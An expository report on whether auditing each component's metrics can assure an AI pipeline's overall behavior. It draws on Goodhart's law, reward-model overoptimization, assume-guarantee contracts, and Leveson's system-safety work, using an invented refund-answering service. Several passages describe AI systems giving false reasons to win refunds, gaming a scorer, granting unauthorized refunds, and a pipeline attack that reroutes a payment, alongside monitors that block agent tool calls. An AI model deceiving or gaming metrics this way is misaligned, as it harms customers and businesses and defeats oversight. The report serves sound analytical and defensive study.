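# Can Auditing Each Component's Metrics Assure the Behavior of a Whole AI Pipeline?

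## Pipelines, interface metrics and the error in question

An AI pipeline is a chain of separately built programs, called components, each of which works on the output of the one before it. Some of these components are machine-learning models. A company that automates its replies to customers, for instance, may use one model to write the answers, another to check them against the rules and another to rank them. Besides text, components often pass along a score, a pass mark or a written specification, which the next component acts on or optimizes for. A standard of this kind is an interface metric.

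Different teams or vendors tend to build the components, so they also tend to test them one at a time. A component audit tests one component's metric by itself, against the local target that the component's makers chose. It is less clear whether passing every component audit limits how far the finished pipeline can drift from its real goal.

### A service that answers refund questions

Suppose a retailer receives questions about refunds. For each question, a language model writes n drafts. A filter blocks the drafts that break the retailer's refund policy. A scorer, also a trained model, rates the remaining drafts from 0 to 1, and a selector sends the customer the draft with the highest rating. Engineers call this best-of-n sampling. The goal is to solve the customer's problem within the retailer's policy, and U is 1 if this happens and 0 otherwise.

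The retailer is invented, but similar services exist. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division now sells customer-service agents that process refunds. The kind of failure that the filter exists to stop has also happened. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy full-price tickets and apply afterwards for a bereavement refund. According to an article from the University of Sydney (2026), the airline had no such policy and refused to pay, and Moffatt sued and won. A scorer trained on readers' opinions might well have rated the chatbot's answer highly, since it was clear and welcome.

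The refund service has all three kinds of interface metric, and an auditor would report something different for each. The written policy is a specification, which the retailer's lawyers give to the language model as instructions. To audit it, the lawyers might rule on 500 past cases and count how often a careful reader of the policy reaches the same ruling. The filter's verdict is a pass mark. An auditor would test the filter on drafts that policy staff have labeled and report two error rates, the share of forbidden drafts that get through and the share of permitted drafts that are blocked. The scorer's rating is a score, and its local target, T, is the share of trained raters who would mark a draft as a correct and complete answer. If the ratings average 0.61 over a sample of drafts and the raters' marks average 0.60, the auditor reports an average error of 0.01.

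Researchers test real scorers in much the same way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained reward models, the scorers that stand in for human preferences when developers tune a language model. A large "gold" model replaced the human judges and labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, a tenth of which the researchers held back to test the scorers. They then optimized against each scorer, in some runs by picking the answer it rated highest out of n, and tracked the gold model's scores for the results. Those scores rose at first and later fell. Each scorer stayed the same throughout, so its result on the held-back pairs did not change.

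### Goodhart's law and its four variants

This pattern is known in economics as Goodhart's law. In the early 1970s several central banks tried to control inflation by targeting monetary quantities that had been stably related to it, and in most cases the relationship broke down once the quantity became a target. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) describe in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* how Charles Goodhart drew the general lesson in 1975. The law is best known in Marilyn Strathern's later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

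Thomas and Uminsky also describe what happened after England's health service adopted targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Some hospitals made patients wait in queues of ambulances. According to official figures, 90% of patients were seen in under four hours, but when researchers surveyed patients, 69% said they had been seen in that time. Patients' memories are also a proxy, but faulty memory seems unlikely to explain the whole 21-point gap.

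*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In the paper's basic model, a regulator cannot observe the goal, so it accepts only states of the world whose proxy value reaches some threshold. The filter's pass mark works much like this threshold, and best-of-n sampling applies similar pressure without a fixed one. The paper distinguishes four mechanisms that produce Goodhart effects.

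Regressional Goodhart occurs when a metric equals the goal plus random error, because picking high values of the metric also picks high values of the error. In the refund service, the top-scoring draft of ten ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the scorer happened to overrate it. Gao and colleagues give the formula for independent, normally distributed quality and noise, which implies that when the two vary equally, half of a draft's lead in score is, on average, noise. Every inexact metric is subject to this effect, and its severity depends on how often very large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports only a weak version of the law when errors are normally distributed, but a negative correlation between metric and goal among the top scores when the errors have a thick enough tail.

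In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Among ordinary drafts, the longer ones may be fuller answers, so the scorer learns to reward length. The highest-scoring of a thousand drafts is then a long essay with the refund deadline buried in the middle. Gao and colleagues use answer length as their illustration, and had seen optimized models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

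A correlation can also fail because somebody acts on it. This is causal Goodhart, which *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares to carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Suppose drafts that cite a policy clause tend to solve the customer's problem, because the model cites clauses mostly in easy cases that the policy plainly covers. If an engineer notices the pattern and tells the model to cite a clause in every answer, scores go up but the number of solved problems doesn't change.

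Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with different aims. For example, a customer's own AI assistant might find that a story of family illness gets generous drafts past the filter and up the ranking, and start telling that story whether or not it is true. Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can't Get?* (2026) describes similar behavior in a simulation where six assistants tried to recover a £350 train fare after the claim window had closed. One assistant told five organizations about the illness of the user's mother and falsely gave it as the reason for the late request. The messages went to simulated recipients, not to a scorer with a known weakness, so this is evidence that assistants will give false reasons, but not that they will tailor those reasons to a metric.

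*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to the fourfold scheme on the grounds that "adversarial" may be too broad a category to be useful, and that the regressional effect does not feel like what the original law was about. For a pipeline's owner, the second objection is mostly about terminology, since noise that selection picks out is an error in the delivered product whatever it is called. Demski and Garrabrant make an observation that matters more in practice, which is that the variants start to appear at successively higher levels of optimization, roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. An auditor who tests the scorer on ordinary drafts is testing it at the lowest of these levels.

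### The error and its three parts

The inputs on which an auditor tested a component form the audit distribution, Q. For the scorer, Q might be a random sample of the language model's drafts. The working distribution, P, consists of the items that the running pipeline selects or produces after its components have acted on one another's metrics. Here, those items are the answers that customers receive. P differs from Q because the filter has removed some drafts and the selector has passed over nearly all the rest. If an engineer then trains the language model to earn higher scores, P changes again. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) likewise argue in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that optimizing against a learned reward model shifts the distribution, so a reward function that was accurate on its training data may still lead to bad behavior.

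Write M for the scorer's rating. The system-level Goodhart error is the average amount by which the metric overstates the goal on what the pipeline delivers:

E_P[M − U]

Here E_P means an average over the working distribution, and E_Q an average over the audit distribution. Adding and subtracting the local target T and the audited average splits the error into three parts:

E_P[M − U] = E_Q[M − T] + (E_P[M − T] − E_Q[M − T]) + E_P[T − U]

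This identity is this report's own bookkeeping, not a theorem from the literature. It holds for any pipeline because the added terms cancel, so it cannot predict how a particular pipeline will behave. It shows which quantity a given test has measured. The term E_Q[M − T] is the audited error. The bracket is the change caused by selection, measured as how much worse the scorer tracks its own target on the delivered answers than on the audit sample. The last term is the average specification gap, T − U, the difference between what the metric officially measures and what the pipeline is for.

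Some invented figures for the refund service:

| Average over | Rating M | Raters' mark T | Solved within policy U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drafts in the audit (Q) | 0.61 | 0.60 | not measured |
| Answers sent (P) | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

The audited error is 0.61 − 0.60 = 0.01. On the answers sent, the scorer overstates its target by 0.90 − 0.69 = 0.21, so selection has added 0.20. The specification gap is 0.69 − 0.64 = 0.05. The total error is 0.01 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.26, which is the difference between the 0.90 on the retailer's dashboard and the 64 in 100 customers whose problem is solved within policy. The audit measured only 0.01 of that total.

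This can happen even if the audit is done well. Ratings could be 0.30 too high on half the drafts and 0.28 too low on the other half, and the average error would still be only 0.01. A selector that picks the highest rating will then mostly send drafts from the overrated half. How large the selection term can grow, and what an auditor would need to know to limit it, is a separate problem.

The specification gap has a different source, and a more accurate scorer does not close it. The raters in the example judge whether a draft looks correct and complete, but they do not see whether the refund arrived. Gao and colleagues make the same distinction: they measured the mismatch between a reward model and its labels, but their setup left out the mismatch between the labels and what people really want. Companies can choose far worse targets than the raters' marks. *Entrepreneur* describes firms that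 measure success by how many customers the chatbot deflects, and so trap people in loops. A scorer could predict deflection perfectly and pass any audit against that target. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe*, a short summary of a CNBC report by Barbara Booth, mentions a customer-service system that granted unauthorized refunds in pursuit of positive reviews. The account is secondhand and names no company, but it describes the same type of error.

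The specification gap in the identity is also an average over P. A retailer might follow up a sample of ordinary drafts and compare the raters' marks with what happened to the customers, but that would estimate E_Q[T − U], and selection can change this figure too. For example, if the false story of family illness would persuade the raters as easily as it persuades the scorer, M and T still agree. The damage is then part of the specification gap, and an audit of the scorer against its raters will not detect it.

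Selection can improve the service even when the error is large. If a randomly chosen draft would have solved 57 problems in a hundred, the selector has raised the figure to 64, and the fault lies in the 0.90 that somebody may rely on. Karwowski and colleagues tested many pairs of true and proxy rewards in small artificial environments, and found that optimization lowered the true reward in 19.3% of their experiments. That rate may not carry over to language models, but it is a good reason not to assume that every imperfect metric is harmful.

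### What an audit might establish

People draw conclusions of different strength from a passing audit. The most modest is that the component meets its target, which for the scorer means that E_Q[M − T] is small. The audit supports this directly, provided that the sample was large enough and the raters were competent. A stronger conclusion is that the pipeline's error has a known upper limit. This requires a number that E_P[M − U] cannot exceed, and therefore some knowledge of both selection and the specification gap. A third conclusion, that the pipeline is safe, depends on how harmful individual errors can be as well as on their average size. A pipeline with an average error of 0.02 could still give away a stranger's account details in one answer in ten thousand, which would barely change the average. Conversely, a pipeline with an error of 0.26 might be quite safe if the worst it can do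 is send a useless letter.

Researchers disagree about how far component audits can support the two stronger claims. Many in formal verification, which proves properties of programs, hold that component guarantees combine into guarantees about the whole system if each component has a contract stating what it assumes of its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. The sociologist Charles Perrow and the engineer Nancy Leveson place the danger in interactions between components, which no test of a single part covers. Leveson's account, called STAMP, treats accidents as failures of control. Engineers who write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, accept a component audit as evidence only within an argument about the whole system.

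## The case that component guarantees compose

The idea that component guarantees add up to system guarantees comes from industries in which no single team can build the whole product. Makers of cars and aircraft buy entire subsystems from suppliers, and many faults appear only when the parts are connected. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, cite market research from 2008 in which 63% of integration and testing tasks in the automotive sector ran late, compared with 30% of architecture and specification tasks. They trace many failures between companies to conditions of use missing from the specification. Without those conditions, a part can meet its specification and still fail in the vehicle.

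People who argue that component guarantees compose want to turn each part's specification into a contract that states the conditions of use alongside the guarantee. They claim that component checks are enough when engineers check against the right specifications, and that engineers can prove whether the specifications are right before anyone assembles the system. They don't claim that any collection of passing component tests makes a system safe.

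### How contracts combine

The theory describes a system by its runs. A run is a complete record of one episode, including everything that passes between the components. For the refund service it would hold the customer's question, the drafts, the filter's verdicts, the ratings and the answer sent. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, define a contract as a pair (A, G), where the assumption A and the guarantee G are both sets of runs. A component M is also a set of runs, namely all those that it allows. M implements the contract if

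M ∩ A ⊆ G

Every run that the component allows and that satisfies the assumption must also satisfy the guarantee. If the surroundings break the assumption, the contract requires nothing of the component. To keep later formulas simple, the theory adds every run outside A to G. The same components still implement the contract, and the condition becomes M ⊆ G.

Suppose the generator's contract assumes that each question is in English and comes with the current refund policy (A₁), and guarantees that every draft is in English and under 300 words (G₁). The scorer's contract assumes English drafts under 300 words (A₂) and guarantees that every rating is within 0.05 of the draft's true quality (G₂).

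A contract (A′, G′) refines another contract (A, G) if its assumption is weaker and its guarantee is stronger, that is, if A′ ⊇ A and G′ ⊆ G. For example, a contract that assumes drafts of up to 500 words and guarantees an error of at most 0.03 refines the scorer's contract above. Any component that implements the new contract also implements the original, so the retailer can install the better scorer wherever the original contract was enough.

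Composition turns two contracts into one for the pair:

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The pair guarantees what each part guarantees. Its assumption starts with A₁ ∩ A₂, the runs that meet both parts' assumptions, and adds every run in which a part breaks its guarantee. Because of this addition, the outside world doesn't have to ensure what the parts guarantee each other. Suppose the question is fine but the generator writes a 900-word draft. This run violates A₂, so it lies outside A₁ ∩ A₂, but it also violates G₁, so the second term includes it. The retailer therefore has to promise the pair's seller English questions and a current policy, but not short drafts, because the generator's guarantee covers length.

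The central result is that if M₁ implements the first contract and M₂ the second, the two together implement the composite contract. This follows because if M₁ ⊆ G₁ and M₂ ⊆ G₂, then the runs that both components allow, M₁ ∩ M₂, lie in G₁ ∩ G₂. The retailer then checks that the composite contract refines the one it wants for the whole service. This check involves only the specifications, so it can be done before the components are finished.

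Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, describe how a company can split a system contract in two, build one part itself and order the other from a supplier. If each part implements its contract, the combination will meet the system contract. Composition also preserves refinement, so either party can replace its part without consulting the other, as long as the new part implements the agreed contract. For a pipeline of models from different vendors, some of whom release new versions every few months, this would take much less work than testing every combination.

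Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes one setting in which AI developers might work this way. Drexler proposed that advanced AI could consist of many services, each with a bounded task, instead of a single agent with open-ended goals. It is easier to write a contract for a bounded task because the developer is more likely to be able to list the inputs the service must accept. But the composition theorem applies to these services only if someone can write the contracts.

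### A bound that does not depend on the number of drafts

The refund service shows how strong a component guarantee can be. For this example, let U be the chance, from 0 to 1, that a draft would solve the customer's problem within policy, so that drafts can be better or worse by degrees. Suppose the scorer's contract guarantees that its rating M is within δ of U on every draft it may receive. The selector guarantees that it picks the draft with the highest M. Call that draft "chosen", and call the draft with the highest U "best". Then

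U(chosen) ≥ M(chosen) − δ ≥ M(best) − δ ≥ U(best) − 2δ

The outer steps use the scorer's guarantee, once for each draft. The middle step uses the selector's guarantee that the chosen draft is rated at least as high as any other. So the customer receives an answer within 2δ of the best one available.

With δ = 0.05, if the best draft has a 0.90 chance of solving the problem, the chosen one has at least a 0.80 chance. It can be exactly 0.80, because the scorer may give a score of 0.85 to both the best draft and a draft with a 0.80 chance, and the selector may break the tie by choosing the worse one.

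The proof does not depend on the number of drafts, n, so the guarantee holds whether the selector picks from ten drafts or ten million. It also holds if the generator has trained for months against the same scorer. The guarantee also limits the system-level Goodhart error, because if M exceeds U by at most δ on every draft, then the average of M − U is at most δ under any working distribution. So when heavy optimization ruins a pipeline's results, as it did for the reward models that Gao and colleagues tested, the scorer was not accurate to within a small δ on all the answers it received.

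The same argument works with other contracts. If the scorer's makers guarantee only that M is within δ of the raters' mark T, and another party guarantees that T is within γ of U, the chosen draft is within 2(δ + γ) of the best. "Best available" refers to the drafts that reach the scorer, so if the generator writes ten bad drafts, or the filter blocks the only good one, the customer gets a bad answer even though the theorem holds. To promise good answers, the retailer also needs a generator that always produces at least one draft worth, for example, 0.90 or more, and a filter that always lets such a draft through. The four guarantees together give U(chosen) ≥ 0.90 − 2δ.

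All of this depends on the words "every draft". The invented scorer from the earlier example rated half the drafts 0.30 too high, so its δ against the raters' marks is at least 0.30. The theorem then places the chosen draft within 0.60 of the best by those marks, which is true and nearly useless. (Limits on average error, which are easier to obtain, behave quite differently under selection.)

### When each part relies on the other

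So far the argument has run in only one direction, from the generator's guarantee to the scorer's assumption. In general, if one component guarantees a property P whenever its surroundings satisfy A, and the other guarantees A unconditionally, then the pair satisfies P. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) calls this the simplest assume-guarantee rule and notes that it does not support circular reasoning.

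Real components often depend on each other, so that each works properly if the other does. By logic alone, these two conditional statements do not prove that either component works, since they are also true when both fail. Whether such circular reasoning is valid depends on the kind of property being proved, as two simple components show. Each holds a flag, x for the first and y for the second, and both flags start at 0. At every tick of a shared clock, the first copies y into x while the second copies x into y.

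For example, the property might be that two flags, x and y, never become 1. The first component guarantees that x is 0 up to tick k + 1 if y has been 0 up to tick k, and the second guarantees the same for y if x has been 0 up to tick k. Both flags are 0 at the start, so both are 0 at tick 1, then at tick 2, and so on forever. The circular argument is sound here because each guarantee lasts one tick longer than the assumption it rests on.

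Now take the property that a flag eventually becomes 1. The first component guarantees that if y is ever 1, x will be 1 later, and the second guarantees the same with x and y swapped. Both guarantees hold, but both flags stay at 0 forever because each component waits for the other. Circular reasoning would wrongly conclude that both flags eventually become 1. Induction has nothing to start from, since the property doesn't set a tick by which the flag must change.

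Computer scientists call the first kind of property a safety property, since any violation happens at a definite step. They call the second kind a liveness property, and no finite part of a run can refute it. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) cites Misra and Chandy's 1981 work as an example of using induction over time to justify circular rules. Cliff Jones developed a similar method, rely-guarantee reasoning, for programs that interfere with each other through shared memory. Incer and colleagues credit Abadi and Lamport with first stating the general principle for composing specifications that separate a component's duties from those of its environment. Such proofs can also cover liveness, but it needs more care. According to *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015), Stark gave a rule for liveness properties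 that do not depend on each other in a circle, and McMillan later found one for some that do.

The contract algebra avoids the mistake about the flags. If the first contract is "if y eventually becomes 1, so does x" and the second is the reverse, their composite guarantees only that both flags become 1 or neither does. The composite also assumes that at least one flag becomes 1, which won't happen in a closed system where each component waits for the other.

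A generator that learns from a scorer's ratings also involves circular reasoning, since the scorer is accurate as long as the drafts resemble those it learned from, and the drafts stay good as long as the scorer is accurate. A developer who concludes that training will therefore end in good answers is arguing about an "eventually" property, and the argument fails for the same reason as the one about the flags. A step-by-step argument by induction could cover the whole of training if, after k updates, the drafts still lay in the region where the scorer is accurate, and no update based on accurate ratings could move them out of it. But updates are meant to raise the drafts' ratings, and moving the drafts out of that region is one way to do so. If this happened partway through training, one would expect the rise and later fall that Gao and colleagues observed. A developer can enforce the missing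 condition by stopping training whenever a draft fails some test, such as a length limit, although the induction then covers only what the test measures.

### What the theorem needs

The composition theorem is undisputed, but using it depends on four premises that the pipeline's owner has to establish by other means. First, each guarantee must hold for every input that the assumption permits. Programmers can sometimes prove this for ordinary code, but for a learned component they usually have only tests, and passing tests don't rule out failure. Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026) calculate in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* that if N independent test episodes all succeed, the probability of failure is at most 1 − β^(1/N), with confidence 1 − β. Their controller for a simulated warehouse robot met its requirement in all 30 test episodes. By their formula, this shows with 95% confidence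 only that it fails in at most about 9.5% of episodes.

Each assumption must also be satisfied, and the same robot shows how this can fail. It has to reach a dock while staying 0.40 meters from a worker who crosses its path. One component reports the worker's position accurately only while the robot turns slowly enough for the camera image and the laser scan to line up. If an engineer asks a language model to write the steering controller and describes only the mission, the resulting controller may turn too fast and corrupt the position reports it depends on. Damera and colleagues prove that a requirement stating only the mission is unsound whenever such a failure is possible. They also prove that unit tests cannot expose the fault if they use ideal stand-ins for the neighboring components, because an ideal stand-in has no assumption that the controller could break.

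Contract theory has an operation that prevents this omission. Given a system contract (A, G) and a contract (A′, G′) for the parts that already exist, the quotient is the least demanding contract for the missing part that still makes the system contract hold:

(A ∩ G′, (G ∩ A′) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G′))

The missing part may rely on the system's assumption and on what the existing parts guarantee. It must deliver the system's guarantee and respect the existing parts' assumptions. For the robot, the quotient adds three limits on turning speed, which an engineer can check on the controller alone. Similarly, a retailer that orders a new generator to work with its existing scorer would find the 300-word limit in the generator's contract. The quotient is perhaps the best argument for this position because it lets component tests catch many integration faults, though only those involving assumptions that the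 existing contracts state.

A contract can refer only to what its vocabulary covers. If the interface between two components carries a draft and a rating, no guarantee there can refer to whether a customer's story of family illness is true. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, call the corresponding requirement fidelity, meaning that the records a contract refers to must remain a valid description of the world. In their example, the records show a payment as within budget, but the service has charged an extra fee, so every check on the records passes even though the client has overspent.

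Finally, the property that people care about has to follow from the guarantees. Ciliberto and colleagues call this adequacy and connect it with Goodhart's law, because an agent that optimizes within a contract's clauses will push hardest where the clauses differ from what the parties intended. In the refund service, this premise requires somebody to supply γ, the bound on the specification gap between T and U.

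### Contracts for language-model systems

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds no general framework for compositional verification of multi-agent systems. It describes contracts between agents as a promising direction but an open problem, because language models' outputs are not deterministic. Several groups built narrower frameworks in 2026, and most avoid this problem by writing contracts about events that can be checked.

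Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write contracts about an agent's tool calls, the commands through which it acts on other systems. One example contract requires approval before any refund and caps the amount at $42. If the agent proposes a $50 refund, a monitor blocks the call before it executes. The monitor contains no learned model, so it always gives the same verdict on the same record. They tested the monitor on SOPBench, a benchmark of tasks with explicit procedures in seven customer-service domains, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. The system correctly blocked forbidden actions in 32% of the relevant tasks without the monitor and 98% with it, while success on permitted tasks hardly changed, from 91% to 90%. A second language model used as the guard instead also reached 98% on forbidden actions, but it blocked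 so much that success on permitted tasks fell to 24%.

This is good evidence that contracts about events can work in practice, but the monitor has trouble with errors in the meaning of what an agent writes or does. The unsafe sessions it missed on R-Judge, a benchmark of recorded agent sessions, had errors of this kind. It could establish that a refund was approved and under the limit, but not that the customer was owed the money. Xiao and colleagues also check each contract separately and describe their work as only a first step toward composition.

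Ciliberto and colleagues prove a composition result. In their framework, an agent must attach to each tool call a machine-checkable proof that the call keeps to a contract, and a small trusted program runs the call only if the proof is correct. They prove that under stated conditions the contract's clauses hold at every moment, even if the agent is hostile. These are safety properties, so the framework cannot guarantee that the agent ever finishes its job. Separate proofs about, say, a payment module and a booking module combine if running one never causes effects that the other's proof ruled out. For example, a merchant may charge an earlier payment while a booking is in progress, so the payment module's proof must allow for this.

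In this framework, the parties agree on a model to make learned judgments and treat its verdicts as the truth. In the running example, a travel agent may book only hotels that a language model with a fixed prompt rates at least 7 out of 10. The agent cannot get around a low rating by asking again, because the system returns the recorded one. But it could search hundreds of hotels for one that the model happens to overrate, and every proof would still succeed. The contract limits what the agent does with the rating, but not how much the rating can differ from the family's actual experience.

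Other contracts track information from one component to the next. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, describe a gateway that approves a payment to a merchant known by an alias. A later component translates the alias into an attacker's account number and signs the result. The signature is valid and the tool is permitted, so each local check passes. Their contracts therefore list which fields each component must preserve and which changes it may make, with evidence for every change. In a test suite they wrote themselves, the full system stopped all 2,560 attacks and completed all 700 harmless tasks, while the best system with some checks missing let through 65.6% of the attacks. The contracts cover who authorized an action and where its details came from, but not whether the action was a good idea.

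Numerical quantities are closer to the scorer's problem. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, gives a rule for how a small disturbance, such as a rewording of the user's question, spreads through a pipeline. Suppose layer j multiplies a disturbance by at most gⱼ, its gain, and layer i gives the same result as long as the disturbance reaching it is below mᵢ. Then the whole pipeline tolerates any initial disturbance below the smallest value of mᵢ divided by the product of the earlier layers' gains. With three layers whose tolerances are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, and gains of 2 and 3 in the first two, the candidates are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.15, so the pipeline tolerates disturbances below 0.15. The rule does compose numerical guarantees, and Koomullil has a machine-checked proof for two layers. But it concerns stability, and a stable scorer can still be wrong. The framework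 explicitly assumes, without proof, judgments such as whether one sentence paraphrases another or whether a document supports a claim. A condition that compares harmless rewordings with changes of meaning also held for only 20–30% of short adversarial questions, against 98–100% of long paragraphs.

If a learned component cannot meet its contract every time, the contract can state a probability instead. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) defines such a contract, under which a buyer can ask a supplier for a part that meets its guarantee in 90% of runs. The contract also specifies the distribution of inputs, so the 90% figure no longer applies if the pipeline sends the part inputs from a different distribution. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, measures the probability that a run satisfies "if the assumption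 holds, so does the guarantee". A run that breaks the assumption counts as a success, so a high probability may mean that the component works well or that the assumption is often broken.

Probabilities are also harder to combine, because multiplying component reliabilities, as engineers commonly do, is correct only if failures are independent. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested this on 18,000 tasks that one agent handed to another. When both agents ran on the same Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. If each agent fails on 10% of tasks, independence implies that both fail on 1%, but an overlap of 90% implies about 9.5%. A checker that runs on the same model as the agent it checks would then miss nearly all of that agent's failures. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly.

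If we assume nothing about whether components fail independently, we have to add up their failure rates, so four components that are each 75% reliable have a guaranteed joint reliability of zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues improve on this by also measuring how often components succeed together. On data from a four-stage pipeline, adding four such measurements to an initial ten raised the guaranteed reliability from about 25% to 41%. Their contracts concern rules that a program can check on each turn, so the guarantee covers compliance with those rules, not the accuracy of a learned score.

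*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking an agent's plan against policy, then against the state of the world, and then during execution. If each layer succeeds with probability 0.95, the failure rates sum to 0.15, so the system's reliability is at least 0.85. The paper also gives a tighter lower bound that adds back the rates at which pairs of layers fail together, but this bound is wrong when all three can fail at once. If all three layers fail on the same 10% of runs and never otherwise, the formula gives a reliability of 1.0 when the true figure is 0.9.

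Bensalem and colleagues' most informative formula is exact. It multiplies the first layer's reliability by the second layer's reliability given that the first succeeded, and by the third's given that both succeeded. These conditional figures depend on which components are upstream, so they are not properties of a single layer. They accept that whenever a developer replaces the underlying language model, the structure of the contracts carries over but someone has to re-estimate the probabilities from new runs. This loses part of the appeal that contracts had for carmakers, who wanted to change one part without retesting the others.

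## The case that failures lie in the interactions

If engineers have to re-estimate a component's reliability whenever one of its neighbors changes, that estimate describes more than the component itself. Safety researchers made similar points about nuclear plants and aircraft decades before anyone chained language models together. They argue that many of the worst accidents come from interactions between parts, so an engineer can check every part, find nothing wrong, and still have an unsafe system.

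### Perrow's normal accidents

Charles Perrow developed his theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) explains that he rated systems on two dimensions. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to affect each other in ways nobody planned or expected, so that operators cannot see what is happening or cannot understand it in time. Tight coupling means each part depends closely on many others, so a change in one quickly changes the rest.

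Perrow worried about the combination of complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system with loose coupling, an event may baffle operators, but they usually have time to contain it. When the coupling is tight, the trouble spreads before they understand it. Perrow called the resulting losses system accidents. He also called them normal, meaning that they are inevitable in a system of this design, even if rare.

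How tightly the refund service is coupled depends on choices that no component audit covers. If a clerk approves each day's refunds the next morning, the clerk can stop a strange run of payments. If the service instead pays within seconds, and the engineers retrain the generator every night on the scorer's ratings, one error in the scorer could lead to thousands of payments and shape the next day's drafts before anyone notices. The same scorer would get the same audit result in both designs.

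Perrow argued that safety devices add complexity of their own and can even cause accidents. In 1966, for example, part of the core of the Fermi reactor in Michigan melted after a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the coolant. Perrow concluded that nobody should build such a system if an accident in it would be catastrophic.

Nancy Leveson and her colleagues accept Perrow's two dimensions but reject this conclusion. Dulac and colleagues object that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which means backup parts and added protection. Engineers can also replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, or design plugs that fit only the right socket. They can loosen the coupling too, as air traffic control does by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct a mistake.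 Designers don't need to foresee every accident, because some protections, such as a ship's lifeboats, are useful whatever the cause.

They also point out that Perrow concentrated on accidents in which several failures combine, and that parts can interact unsafely even when none of them has failed. This is the more important correction for a pipeline's owner, because a component audit checks for failures.

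### Safety as a control problem

Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, distinguishes reliability from safety, which engineers often treat as the same property. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning events that involve an unplanned and unacceptable loss. A chemical plant can reliably produce its chemicals while releasing poison into the air. An operator who ignores the prescribed procedure is unreliable, but may prevent an accident if the procedure is wrong for the situation. Leveson uses the term "component-interaction accident" for an accident in which every part satisfies its individual requirements and the loss arises from how the parts work together.

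A harmless example comes from the handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018). A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Parked cars on the region's ferries move with their engines off, so the device worked as its makers intended and disabled them. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

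Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a matter of enforcing constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Controllers enforce these constraints by sending commands, called control actions, and receive feedback on the results. A controller may be a program, a person or an institution, so an airline's control structure extends from the brake computer through the pilots to the regulator. Each controller has a process model, which is its internal picture of the state of what it controls.

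In STAMP, an accident happens when the control structure fails to enforce a constraint. It can fail because a part breaks, because a controller's process model is wrong, or because conditions change and a rule that was sound no longer is. STAMP therefore includes all the causes that engineers traditionally look for and adds others.

Leveson and Thomas also state when it is safe to study parts separately and combine the results. The parts must operate independently, behave the same alone as in the whole, and be free of feedback loops. Engineers must also be able to examine the interactions between two parts at a time. A machine's weight meets these conditions, so an engineer can weigh the parts and add up the figures. The refund service does not meet them, because its scorer was far less accurate on the answers sent than in the audit, and training the generator on the scorer's ratings adds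 a feedback loop.

### The loss of the Mars Polar Lander

Leveson's leading example is the Mars Polar Lander, which reached Mars on December 3, 1999, and never made contact after its descent. It sent no data during the descent, so nobody can be certain what happened. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the project for NASA. Its review board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) nevertheless finds little doubt that the probable cause was the landing software shutting down the engines too early.

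The lander unfolded its three legs about 1,500 meters above the surface. Each leg carried a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground, and the jolt of unfolding could trigger a false signal. In tests, these signals typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row, so a false signal lasting 20 milliseconds or more would always count as a touchdown, and one lasting between 10 and 20 milliseconds might.

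The software could not act on this record until the radar reported an altitude of 40 meters, about a minute later. It then checked whether any sensor was stuck in the "on" position. None was, because the false signals had ended. But the program had no instruction to clear the earlier record of a touchdown, so it turned off the engines. The lander would have fallen the last 40 meters and hit the ground at about 22 meters per second, or 50 miles per hour.

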